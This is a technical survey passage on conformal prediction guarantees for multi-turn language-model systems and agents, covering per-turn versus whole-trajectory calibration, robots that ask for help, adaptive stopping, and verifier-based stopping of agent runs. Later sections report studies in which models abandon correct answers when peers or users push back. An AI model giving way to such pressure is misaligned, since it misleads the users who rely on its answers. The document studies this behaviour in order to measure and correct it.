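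Quach and colleagues state that the i.i.d. assumption of their conformal method excludes multi-turn dialogue, where successive prompts are dependent. One workaround is to calibrate each turn separately. A developer collects many conversations and sets a threshold for each turn using the scores of the right answers at that turn. If new conversations resemble the old ones, each turn then has a valid guarantee, but the conversation as a whole does not.

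### What five 90% guarantees add up to

Suppose a conversation has five turns, and the answer set at each turn contains the right answer 90% of the time. If misses at different turns are independent, all five sets contain it in $0.9^5$, or 59%, of conversations. If the misses always fall in the same conversations, the figure is 90%. In the worst case, no conversation has more than one miss, so one tenth of conversations go wrong only at turn 1, another tenth only at turn 2, and so on, which leaves 50% without a miss. The average number of misses per conversation is 0.5 in all three cases, so a developer cannot tell from that number alone which case applies.

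The same difficulty affects confidence scores. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives a counterexample in which one fair coin flip determines whether each of two steps succeeds. A confidence of 50% is correct for each step, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But the run succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never succeeds if the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails.

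For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two steps each succeed with probability 90%, the probability that both succeed is 81% plus $9\rho$ percentage points, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their successes. This probability ranges from 80%, when $\rho$ is at its minimum of about $-0.11$, to 90%, when $\rho$ is 1. Independent steps give 81%, which is much closer to the worst case than to the best.

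For longer runs, let $R_k$ be the chance that the first $k$ steps all succeed and $q_k$ the chance that step $k$ succeeds given that all earlier ones did. Multiplying the $q_k$ gives the exact chance of a clean run. Multiplying the overall rates $p_k$ does not, and the survey derives the gap at each step:

$$q_k-p_k=\rho_k\sqrt{\Big(\frac{1}{R_{k-1}}-1\Big)\,p_k(1-p_k)}$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the correlation between success at step $k$ and having no earlier failures. If it is 0.2 at every step after the first, five 90% steps all succeed 67% of the time instead of 59%. The survey also proves that the error from multiplying the $p_k$ is at most the sum of these gaps, which is 12 points in this example. For a given correlation, the gap grows as runs without failures become rarer, so the bound soon becomes useless. In a typical run of 20 steps, it exceeds 100 points once the correlations reach about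 0.13.

### How strongly step errors go together

Few researchers have measured these correlations. The survey measured them for chains of questions under four conditions and found a small positive correlation in one, where the reasoning chains shared a context. This is weak evidence, because the interval barely excluded zero and the analysis did not correct for testing four conditions. The result was clearer on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in which each action changes what the agent sees next. The correlation there was positive for both models tested, and multiplying the step rates understated the chance of a run without errors at every length beyond a few steps.

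*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studies a two-stage system that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. The correlation between misses at the two stages averaged 0.30 and ranged from 0 to 0.78, depending on the task and model. Pairing the stages in different ways suggested that the correlation came from inputs that are hard at both stages, not from using the same model twice.

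Li also describes how the measured correlation can be misleading. If the category chosen at the first stage determines which labels the second stage may consider, a wrong category removes the right label, so the second stage must fail too. The correlation is then near 1 even though the second model has contributed nothing to it. Giving the second stage an independent task removed this effect.

Positive correlation between misses raises the chance of a clean run, because it concentrates the misses in fewer conversations. But a developer cannot assume it in a guarantee without evidence that the system has it. A run may also succeed without being clean. The formulas above count a run as failed if any step fails, but a retrieval system that finds nothing useful at turn 1 may still find the right passage at turn 2.

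### Dividing the error budget

The simplest fix is to allow fewer misses at each turn. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their individual chances, even if the events are dependent. If each of five turns misses at most 2% of the time, at most 10% of conversations contain a miss. A developer can also divide the 10% unequally, allowing 6% for a difficult turn and 1% for each of the other four.

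This method is too cautious mainly when misses coincide, so its reputation for excessive caution is only partly deserved. If misses are independent, five turns with 98% coverage each give 90.4% for the whole conversation, which is close to the 90% target. If they coincide, coverage for the whole conversation could be as high as 98%, with larger answer sets than the target requires. Li tested an even division with six language models on two data sets and found an average coverage of 92.7% for the two stages together, against a target of 90%.

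Smaller error budgets also require more calibration data. A 90% threshold requires at least nine calibration conversations, a 98% threshold requires 49, and the 99% threshold used for ten turns requires 99. At these minimum sizes, the threshold is the worst score in the calibration set.

Multiplying the separate guarantees would allow slightly looser budgets, but it requires each turn's miss rate to stay within its budget among conversations with no earlier miss. Ordinary calibration controls only the rate among all conversations. Li examined two other ways to improve on the even division. The first records both stages on the same runs and counts how many runs contain a miss. With a large enough sample, the resulting bound on the miss rate was 13.7% tighter than the even division, but with too small a sample it was looser. The second keeps the stages' separate certificates and allows for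 how often their misses overlap, and its gain averaged only 0.6%.

A guarantee for the particular conversation so far would be more useful still. In *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025) consider this for systems that ask a series of questions before answering, such as a model that questions a patient. They call such a guarantee intractable in general, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. With 20 possible questions, there are 3.2 million sequences of five, and a calibration set would need many examples of each. They therefore set one threshold for each conversation length, which is valid on average over histories of that length.

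### Calibrating the worst step

The other repair treats the whole trajectory as one observation. For calibration trajectory $i$, let $s_{it}$ be the score of the right answer at step $t$, where a higher score means a worse fit. Keep only the worst:

$$M_i=\max_t s_{it}$$

With $n$ calibration trajectories, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of $M_1,\dots,M_n$, with the same $k$ as in split conformal prediction. At each step of a new trajectory, the answer set contains every option that scores at or below this threshold.

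The right answer is in the set at every step exactly when the worst of its scores, $M_{n+1}$, is at or below the threshold. If the $n+1$ trajectories are exchangeable, then so are $M_1,\dots,M_{n+1}$, because the same formula produces each of them. The usual rank argument then gives

$$P(\text{right answer in the set at every step})\ge 1-\alpha$$

Steps in the same trajectory may depend on each other in any way, because the proof never compares them. Trajectories may also differ in length. A developer with 200 recorded conversations of five turns each has a calibration set of 200 members, not 1,000.

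The method needs scores on a comparable scale. If one step's scores are always high, that step will set the threshold, and the sets at the other steps will be larger than necessary. The method also needs every step's score for the same trajectories. Li notes that a company whose stages come from different vendors may have only separate certificates, or a log of passes and failures. In that case, Li says, the company has to divide the budget. Li recommends calibrating the stages jointly whenever possible.

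Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, compared the approaches on a three-stage system that finds names in news text, links them to an encyclopedia and assigns each a type. At a 90% target, separate calibration covered all three stages 86.5% of the time, a divided budget 93.4% and worst-stage calibration 96.4%. These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because Kotte's scores use the probability of the label the model predicted, not that of the right label. A stage therefore counts as covered when the model is confident enough, whether or not it is correct. At an 80% target, worst-stage calibration reached only 76.6% coverage. The theorem holds at every target, so the shortfall must be due to chance or to some departure from the theorem's conditions. Support for the method has to come from its proof and from better tests than these.

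### Robots that ask for help

Some of those tests come from robotics. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues proposed KnowNo, in which a language model lists possible next actions and a conformal threshold selects a subset of them. If the subset contains only one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person for help. For example, it might ask which of several bowls to microwave, since the wrong one could cause a fire. For plans with several steps, KnowNo calibrates the worst score, which is the lowest confidence the model gives to a right action anywhere in the plan.

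In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) applied the idea to agents that follow written directions through photographed buildings. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring viewpoint or stops. They first tested the theorem in a setting where its assumption holds, by splitting one pool of routes at random 300 times. Across six combinations of agent and data set and three target levels, the average share of routes on which every correct action was covered differed from the target by at most 0.17 percentage points.

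They then calibrated on familiar buildings and tested on new ones, and coverage of whole routes fell below the target in all but one combination. Coverage of single steps was better. For the DUET agent at a 90% target, the worst-step method covered 96.5% of steps in one data set, with an average of 6.7 actions per set. A threshold calculated from pooled steps covered 85.4%, with an average of 2.6 actions. The new buildings may explain part of the pooled method's shortfall. The worst-step method covered more steps because its sets were more than twice as large.

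DUET completed 71.2% of routes alone. With help, it completed 91.1% when it asked at every set with more than eight actions (an ask rate of 32.3%), and 98.8% when it asked at every set with more than one action (an ask rate of 68.7%). The helper was a simulator that always gave the right move. Feliren and colleagues point out that their coverage result does not apply to these assisted routes, because help changes what the agent sees afterwards.

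Calibration can account for human help if the calibration runs include it. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a person labels the right action at each stage of a calibration run, and the robot carries it out. In use, the robot also takes the right action if that is the only one in its prediction set, or if it asks for help and gets a correct reply. Until a prediction set first misses the right action, the deployed run therefore follows the same kind of path as the calibration runs, and the guarantee carries over. The guarantee fails if the helper makes mistakes. Yuan and colleagues calibrated on 80 runs with two or three decisions each and reported coverage of at least their 85% target. With 40 test runs, the standard error is almost 6 percentage points, so the experiment could not have detected a modest shortfall.

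### Stopping early with MiCP

A retrieval system only has to end with the right answer, unlike a robot, which has to be right at every step. It can stop searching once it has found that answer, so the main risk is stopping too soon. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this risk with a method called MiCP. The researchers, a different group from the one that ran the coding problems, present it as the first conformal framework for multi-turn reasoning, although Chan and colleagues had already used thresholds for each conversation length.

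MiCP follows a single chain of searches, because branching would be too expensive. Three sampled answers at each of five turns would already produce 243 chains. At each turn the system does the following:

1. It retrieves ten passages from Wikipedia and discards those whose relevance score is below a calibrated threshold, chosen to keep about 90% of the useful passages that the searches can find.
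2. It samples 15 answers from the model and groups those with the same meaning.
3. It measures how widely the answers spread over the groups, using an entropy that is 0 if all 15 agree and close to 1 if they all differ.
4. It stops if the answers agree closely enough for that turn, and otherwise searches again.

After stopping, the system returns the set of all groups, from any turn, whose share of the samples reaches a final threshold. If it has used all its turns, it adds the label "Can't Answer" to the set.

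The stopping thresholds come from the calibration questions on which stopping would be a mistake, namely those still running at turn $t$ whose right answer has not yet appeared among the samples. MiCP sets the threshold so that only a fraction $\alpha_t$ of these questions show enough agreement to stop. Let $c_t$ be the share of running questions whose right answer has appeared by turn $t$, and $c$ the share of all questions whose right answer appears at some turn. The budgets must satisfy

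$$\sum_t(1-c_t)\,\alpha_t\le(1-c)\,\alpha$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 10% and 40% of questions never get a right answer. The right-hand side is then 4%. Suppose also that there are three turns, and that the right answer is missing for 60%, 50% and 40% of the questions still running at turns one, two and three. An equal division then allows each turn to stop wrongly on about 2.7% of the questions without a right answer. A developer can instead give more of the budget to early turns, which reduces the number of searches. MiCP chooses the division by trying many combinations on a separate set of questions.

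The researchers tested MiCP on five question-answering data sets with three models, using 300 questions each for tuning, calibration and testing. They also ran a ReAct version on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The table gives results for two of the models, averaged over targets from 75% to 95%. The figures in brackets are the set sizes when the system always uses all three turns.

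| Data set | Qwen3.5-9B: turns | Qwen3.5-9B: answers in set | GPT-4o-mini: turns | GPT-4o-mini: answers in set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2.56 | 10.8 (11.5) | 2.50 | 3.5 (2.7) |
| HotpotQA, ReAct | 2.52 | 11.9 (12.9) | 2.59 | 4.4 (3.8) |
| Natural Questions | 2.62 | 19.6 (21.2) | 3.00 | 5.8 (5.8) |
| TriviaQA | 2.53 | 5.6 (5.8) | 2.49 | 2.0 (2.0) |
| MuSiQue | 2.71 | 43.3 (42.0) | 2.87 | 19.6 (25.1) |
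| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 1.78 | 7.3 (8.6) | 2.29 | 4.0 (4.2) |

Across the three models, MiCP used about 13% fewer turns than a system that never stops early. The largest saving, 41%, was for Qwen3.5-9B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions come from templates. The answer sets grew in 5 of the 18 combinations of model and task, although Zhou and colleagues write that they became consistently smaller. A version tuned only to minimise turns usually stopped earlier and returned smaller sets. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it reduced Qwen3.5-9B to 1.47 turns and 6.5 answers. An operator mainly concerned about cost would do better with that version, because both versions have the same coverage target.

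Coverage was at or above the target for nearly every data set and target level, in both ReAct and adaptive retrieval. But if the model never samples the right answer, a set that includes "Can't Answer" counts as correct. If the right answer appears among the samples for 60% of questions, the system can reach 90% coverage while giving the user a set with the right answer only 54% of the time. "Can't Answer" also appears in every set that the system returns after its last turn, along with any other answers that passed the threshold. A user learns very little from a set of 43 possible answers and "Can't Answer", even if it counts as covered.

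### Which parts of the guarantee have a proof

A MiCP run can fail in two ways. It can stop before the right answer has appeared, and the budgets limit this to a share $(1-c)\alpha$ of all runs. Or the right answer can appear in time but fall below the final threshold. That happens in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the runs in which the answer appeared before the stop, and those runs make up at most a share $c$ of the total. Together the failures come to at most

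$$(1-c)\,\alpha+c\,\alpha=\alpha$$

so the design is sound in principle. The published proof divides the runs differently, and less successfully. It applies the rank argument to every question whose right answer would appear at some turn, including those on which the system stops too early to see it. No final threshold can rescue such a run. The description of the method leaves these questions out of the calibration, while the theorem includes them.

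The accounting above also requires the true values of $c$ and $c_t$, which MiCP estimates from the calibration set. The theorem treats these estimates as exact, so the stated guarantee is approximate in finite samples. With 300 questions the error is probably small. For example, if 40% of calibration questions never get a right answer but the true share is 37%, the limit on failures rises from 10% to 10.3%.

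The effect of reusing the calibration questions is harder to quantify. The same 300 questions determine the passage filter, the stopping thresholds and the final threshold. The rank argument requires symmetry between the calibration questions and a new question, but only the calibration questions have influenced the system. The stopping thresholds also depend on little data. If 150 calibration questions still lack a right answer at some turn and the budget is 2.7%, the threshold depends on only the four or so questions with the lowest entropy.

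The proof for the passage filter treats each useful passage as a separate calibration example, but a question may have several, and those found by the same searches are likely to have related scores. This is the same error as treating several runs of one coding problem as independent. The stopping rule is also inconsistent. MiCP derives the threshold from the entropy of the answers, but the rule as written compares that threshold with the share of the largest group. The proof requires the same quantity in both places.

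Searching for a good division of the budget does not weaken the guarantee, because the search uses separate questions. The guarantee for the final threshold would also have a full finite-sample proof if the developer fixed the filter and the stopping rule first and then calibrated the threshold on fresh questions.

Quach and colleagues' method can also close these gaps if each example is a complete run rather than a single prompt. It fixes a list of complete configurations, each with its own thresholds, and counts how often each one fails on the calibration examples. A configuration passes if so few failures would be unlikely if its true failure rate were above the limit. For a limit of 10%, a 5% chance of error and 300 independent runs, a configuration passes with at most 21 failures, so its observed failure rate has to be 7% or lower, which is stricter than the limit itself. To test several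 configurations, the method orders them using other data and stops at the first one that does not pass. Dependence between turns no longer matters, because each run counts as one success or failure.

### New conversations must resemble the old ones

Every repair so far works without independent turns but still requires comparable conversations. The drop in route coverage in new buildings was fairly mild. Li found a far more severe case by calibrating classifiers on one collection of network traffic and running them on another. In all 12 combinations tested, the answer sets never contained the right label, even where the model's top choice was right in as many as 78% of cases. The failure was easy to notice here because at least 96% of the sets were empty.

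Changing how a system chooses its questions can have a similar effect. Chan and colleagues calibrate on questions that are either chosen at random or proposed by a model when prompted directly. In deployment, their method picks the question expected to shrink the answer set most. The guarantee averages over the histories that the calibration questions produce, which can differ from those in deployment.

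Users' replies also affect the trajectory. The MiCP experiments involved a model and a search engine but no people, so they provide no evidence about conversations with users. If a company calibrates on paid testers who answer every clarifying question, but its customers rephrase the request or give up, the customers' later turns come from a different distribution than the calibration data.

The threshold can change what users do. It determines how many possible answers a customer sees, and a customer who sees three will reply differently from one who sees a single answer. Conversations recorded before the company chose the threshold therefore don't show how people react to it. The company can choose a provisional threshold from old conversations, put it into use, and count failures in a few hundred new conversations with different users. The test of 300 runs applies directly to that count,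 as long as the company does not adjust the threshold and then retest it on the same conversations.

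## When other speakers change the model's answer

A conformal threshold can fail even when the questions stay the same, because other speakers can change how the model scores the answers. This can happen when several models read each other's answers before choosing one, or when a user disagrees with the model. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, measured this effect in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They calibrated answer sets on multiple-choice questions that the models answered alone. Then they had the models answer the same questions after reading six one-line messages, apparently from other models, that each named an answer.

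The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a science test, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each option's score was one minus the probability the model gave it. The table shows coverage, averaged over three runs with freshly written messages.

| What the model read before answering | Target 90% | Target 95% |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Six peers giving the same wrong answer | 73.9% | 86.4% |
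| Six peers giving mixed answers | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| Six peers giving the right answer | 94.1% | 99.8% |

Coverage fell only when the peers were unanimous and wrong. The three runs reused about 300 questions, so their close agreement is weak evidence that the result holds for other questions. But even if we count each question once for all four models, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, far less than the 16-point drop. In a broader test with six models and seven kinds of task, coverage fell to 69.8%.

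The peers in this experiment were wrong on every question, which would not happen in a real system. If the figures in the table carried over to a real system, overall coverage would fall below 90% only when the peers were unanimously wrong on more than about a fifth of the questions. Below that share, gains on the other questions would keep the average at 90% or above, but coverage would still be 74% on the questions where the peers were unanimously wrong. Coverage on those questions could be even lower, because real peers tend to be wrong together on hard questions.

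### Counting what leaves the sets and what enters

Let $s_0$ be the score of the right answer when the model works alone, $s_1$ its score after the model has read the peers, and $\tau$ the threshold. The set contains the right answer when the score is at or below $\tau$. The loss of coverage is therefore

$$P(s_0\le\tau<s_1)-P(s_1\le\tau<s_0)$$

The first term is the share of questions whose right answer leaves the set, and the second is the share whose right answer enters it. In the first of the three runs, the right answer left the set on 19.8% of questions and entered it on 3.2%. The difference of 16.6 points equals the measured loss of coverage for that run. With mixed peers, the right answer left on 2.0% of questions and entered on 6.1%, so coverage rose by 4.1 points.

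Wrong peers sometimes bring the right answer into the set. On most of the questions that the sets initially missed, the model was confident in a wrong answer of its own. The peers drew probability away from that answer, and some of it went to the right one.

Calibrating each model separately does not solve the problem. With separate thresholds, coverage under unanimous wrong peers was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B, 74% for Mistral-7B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B. Llama's weakness had not shown under the shared threshold because that threshold kept every option with a probability of at least 0.04%. Being confident when alone did not protect models either. Qwen and Gemma alone assigned about the same average probability to the right answer, but the peers lowered it by 0.75 for Qwen and by only 0.15 for Gemma. The larger Qwen2.5-32B was the most confident model when alone, and its coverage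 fell to 63%.

### Why weighting the questions does not help

Weighted conformal prediction is the standard correction when calibration questions differ from those in use. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, designed it for cases in which the mix of questions changes but the relation between a question and its right answer does not. The method needs the likelihood ratio

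$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{cal}}(x)}$$

which is how much more common question $x$ is in use than it was during calibration. For a new question $x$, calibration example $i$ then gets the weight

$$p_i(x)=\frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j)+w(x)}$$

The new question gets the remaining weight, $w(x)$ divided by the same sum. Its score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely high. The threshold is the smallest score for which the calibration examples with that score or lower have a total weight of at least $1-\alpha$.

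The proof adapts the rank argument for ordinary conformal prediction. Suppose we know the $n+1$ examples but not which one is new. Each is equally likely to be the new one if there is no shift, but under a shift, example $i$ is the new one with probability proportional to $w(X_i)$. The weights account for this.

Suppose 20 of 100 calibration examples are hard questions, but 60% of the questions in use are hard. Each hard example then has a ratio of 3 and each easy one a ratio of 0.5. A common formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the sum of the ratios by the sum of their squares, which gives 50 here. The correction restores average coverage, but the threshold is about as uncertain as one calculated from 50 examples.

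Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. Changing the mix of test cases lowered coverage from 90.2% to 82.2%, and weighting raised it to 90.8%. With weighting, coverage varied more from trial to trial than it had without the shift, as expected with a smaller effective sample.

The same difficulty affects guarantees for a particular calibration set. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), a rare kind of input becomes 21 times as common, while all others stay almost as common. A bound that depends only on the largest ratio of new to old frequency effectively divides the size of the calibration set by 21, although nearly every example keeps about its full weight.

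In the peer experiment, the questions are the same in calibration and in use, so $w(x)=1$ for every question. The weighted threshold therefore equals the ordinary one, and Hu and Su found identical coverage with and without weights. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a similar correction for changes in the mix of right answers, but that mix has not changed here either.

If the peers' messages count as part of the input $x$, the mix of inputs has changed. But no calibration input contained any messages, so the denominator of the ratio is zero for every input with peers. The new question then takes all the weight, and the method has to return every option. Hu and Su add that someone who controls the messages can change them after the developer has estimated a ratio, so there may be no fixed distribution to estimate.

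### When the system chooses its own next query

Weights are far more useful when the system itself causes the shift by a known rule. Suppose the system shows the model its peers' answers on a random 10% of calibration questions and a random 50% of questions in use. The weights are then 5 for questions with peers' answers and about 0.56 for the rest, which the developer can calculate without estimating anything. The peers must still behave as they did during calibration.

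A system that learns from its data before choosing adds a complication. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) study a protein engineer who trains a model on measured proteins and uses it to propose a new one. The proposal depends on the training data, and they call this feedback covariate shift. How well a given protein works still doesn't depend on how it was chosen, and the engineer knows the rule that produced the proposal.

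Let $p_D(x)$ be the probability that the system proposes input $x$ after training on data set $D$, and $p(x)$ its probability in the original data. For each candidate answer $y$ to the new input $x$, example $i$ gets a weight proportional to

$$\frac{p_{D_{-i}\cup\{(x,y)\}}(X_i)}{p(X_i)}$$

where $D_{-i}$ is the training data without example $i$. If example $i$ had been the new one, the system would have trained on the other examples and $(x,y)$ instead, and might have made different proposals. The ratio takes this into account, and the resulting sets have at least the promised coverage.

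Computing these weights may require training a new model for every example and every candidate answer. With 100 examples and four candidates, that would be 404 models, which is impractical for a large language model. The alternative is to train on one part of the data and calibrate on the rest. The rule for choosing inputs is fixed once training is finished, so the ordinary weights apply.

Knowing the rule is still not enough if the system's choices differ too much from those made during calibration. Chan and colleagues' question-asking system, for example, can calibrate on randomly chosen questions but picks the most informative ones in use. When it asks five questions from a list of 20, it follows only one of the 3.2 million possible sequences for any given set of replies. Calibration conversations that match that sequence have a ratio of 3.2 million and all others have a ratio of zero,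 so almost none of the calibration data would count.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, avoid this by limiting the ratio. They build on a 2024 paper in which Prinster and colleagues extended the weights to several rounds of choices. The 2024 guarantee holds for any policy (a rule that assigns probabilities to actions) fixed in advance, but it fails if a developer estimates the risk of many policies and then deploys the boldest one that looks safe. As in a prompt search, the selection favours policies whose estimated risk is too low by chance.

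The newer method starts from a safe policy $\pi_0$ and an improved but untested policy $\pi$, and combines them:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big)$$

If the safe policy takes an action 1% of the time and the new one 20% of the time, $\beta=5$ caps it at 5% before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The method tries increasing values of $\beta$ and keeps the last one before the weighted estimate of the risk, with an allowance for the unknown next case, exceeds the limit $\alpha$. The search for a policy is thus part of the calibration. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most

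$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ would change, in relative terms, if one example were replaced. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, the bound is 11.8%.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that proposes sequences in a simplified version of molecule design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon violated the constraints. Controlled versions kept violations down, and some found slightly better sequences because they wasted fewer trials. But those gains came with violation limits above 60%, so they do not show that a strict limit would preserve sequence quality. The exact weights are impractical to compute, and the experiments used approximations that the theorem does not cover. The method assumes that the situations the system meets do not themselves shift, so it cannot correct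 for peers or users who start to behave differently.

### A bound for changes nobody can measure

A developer who does not know the likelihood ratio can still limit how much coverage is at stake. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) give each calibration example a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, fixed before seeing the data, with more weight on examples that are likely to resemble the new one. With no assumption about the data, coverage is at least

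$$1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^n\tilde w_i\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(R,R^{(i)}\big),\qquad \tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $R$ is the ordered list of all $n+1$ scores, and $R^{(i)}$ is the same list with the new score and score $i$ swapped. The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the weights do not reduce coverage. Likelihood-ratio weights, however, lose their guarantee if a developer applies them to a shift that did not occur.

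For independent examples, each distance in the sum is at most $2d-d^2$, where $d$ is the distance between the distributions of one calibration score and the new score. In the peer experiment, a score falls at or below the threshold 90% of the time without peers and 74% of the time when the peers unanimously give a wrong answer, so $d$ is at least 0.16. This version of the bound therefore cannot guarantee more than about 61% coverage, compared with the 74% that Hu and Su measured.

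Fixed weights can reduce the possible loss by at most a tenth. Every calibration example comes from a model working alone, so all of them are equally far from the new situation. Lowering all the weights together shrinks the sum, but at a 90% target the examples must keep at least 90% of the total weight, or the set will contain every option.

The method works better for gradual drift, where recent examples are closer to the present than old ones. In an Australian record of electricity use, Barber and colleagues found that ordinary conformal sets fell far below 90% coverage for a long stretch, while weighted sets stayed close to it. In *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023) extended the bound to other losses, such as the share of right labels that a set leaves out. In a simulation of drift, they multiplied the weight by 0.99 for each step into the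 past. An example 100 steps old then counts 37% as much as a new one, and the total weight never exceeds 99, however long the record, which limits how precise the threshold can become.

### Calibrating with the peers present

Collecting calibration scores under the same social pressure restored coverage in the peer experiment. Hu and Su tested this on a combined predictor that averages the four models' probabilities. Its coverage fell from 90.1% to 75.7% when the peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, and recalibration brought it back to 90.0%. The usual proof applies again because calibration and test scores now come from the same conditions.

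Recalibration lowered the probability an option needed to enter the set from 10.3% to 0.9%, which increased the average set size from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. Three options picked at random would contain the right answer 75% of the time, so a 90% guarantee with sets this large gives a user rather little information.

This matters for systems that, like the robots running KnowNo, ask a person unless the set contains a single answer. With no peers and the original threshold, the combined predictor would have acted without asking on 44.6% of questions. After recalibration, under pressure from the peers, it would have done so on 3.6%. Recalibration also reduced how often the set held only the wrong answer, from 12.1% to 2.6% of the questions where the peers had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

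Recalibration needs examples in which the peers are wrong roughly as often as they will be in use. A system can detect when its peers agree and could apply a separate threshold, but it cannot determine whether they are right. Coverage under that threshold would average over questions where the peers are right and questions where they are wrong. If they are usually right when they agree, the threshold would still be too strict for the questions where they are wrong.

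Developers choosing between models can at least measure how often each one changes its answer under pressure. Across six models, Hu and Su found a rank correlation of −0.89 between this rate and coverage under pressure, and −0.71 on a wider set of tasks. Accuracy without peers did not predict coverage reliably. Six models are too few to settle the ranking, but the test takes few resources to run.

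### When a user pushes back

A user's disagreement can also make a model's stated or measured confidence misleading. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026; not the group that proposed SIREN) asked three open models factual questions, then replied with messages meant to persuade the models to change their answers. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens.

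A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure calibration error, Zhang and colleagues grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions from TriviaQA, this error rose from 6.4 percentage points on the first answer to 26.4 on the second, mostly because the model became overconfident. In 23.7% of the conversations where confidence rose, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

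Their correction, MTCal, is a small network that estimates confidence from the language model's internal activity. They trained it so that its confidence estimates would match the accuracy of groups of answers, separately for each turn. On the same test, its error was 5.0 points at the first turn and 2.3 at the second. A version trained on all turns together had an error of 8.4 points overall but 21.3 points at the second turn, after users had pushed back.

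MTCal has no coverage guarantee and requires access to the model's internals. It transferred well to new sets of questions, but the persuasive messages came from the same collection. The conversations also ended as soon as the model changed its original answer, so results for later turns cover only cases in which it had kept that answer until then. A developer who wants a guarantee for real conversations would have to calibrate on whole trajectories that include pushback, or keep updating the threshold as feedback arrives.

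In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on three sets of clinical questions, measuring their answers rather than their confidence. The model first chose between the right answer and one wrong option. Each later turn added another wrong option, and the model chose whether to keep its answer or switch. A question counted as correct only if the model kept the right answer throughout. On MedQA, a set based on American medical licensing exams, average accuracy was 57.4% when the models saw all options at once and 41.0% in the conversation.

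Three Qwen3 models account for much of that drop, falling from between 58% and 70% to about 6%. After answering "none of the above", they accepted right and wrong suggestions equally often, a little under half the time. That looks more like random replies to the stick-or-switch question than like deference, since a deferential model would switch nearly every time. Without these three models, the average drop is 7.5 points instead of 16.4. Some of the remaining drop may reflect the number of chances to fail, since a single wrong turn counts as a failure.

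Guo and colleagues also report that models gave up a correct "none of the above" much more readily than a correct diagnosis. That comparison is unreliable because their table uses the accuracy figures as the starting point for both, but this does not affect the switching rates. GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, lost less than one point of accuracy on MedQA. After a correct "none of the above", it accepted the right answer about 90% of the time on all three sets. It accepted a wrong suggestion 4% of the time on MedQA, but about 20% on each of the other two.

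## Stopping an agent partway through a task

An agent that repairs software or searches the web may work for dozens of steps, and its operator pays for all of them even if the run fails. Many operators therefore use a verifier, a second model that scores the agent's progress after every step, and stop a run when its scores look bad. This can also stop runs that would have succeeded. A stopping rule's false alarm rate is the share of runs it stops among those that would have succeeded, and its detection rate is the share it stops among those that would have failed. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025, shows how to limit the false alarm rate even though the rule checks each run many times.

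### Why a calibrated score is not enough

Stopping every run to which the verifier gives a 1% chance of success or less doesn't guarantee a 1% false alarm rate, even with a single check and a perfectly calibrated verifier. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, such a verifier gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. Of 100,000 runs, 99,000 get the low score, and 495 of these would succeed, as would 500 of the other 1,000. The rule stops all the low-scoring runs, so it stops 495 of the 995 runs that would have succeeded, a false alarm rate of about 50%.

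Only 0.5% of the stopped runs would have succeeded, as the score correctly predicts. But the false alarm rate is the share of successful runs that the rule would stop, so it also depends on how often the agent succeeds.

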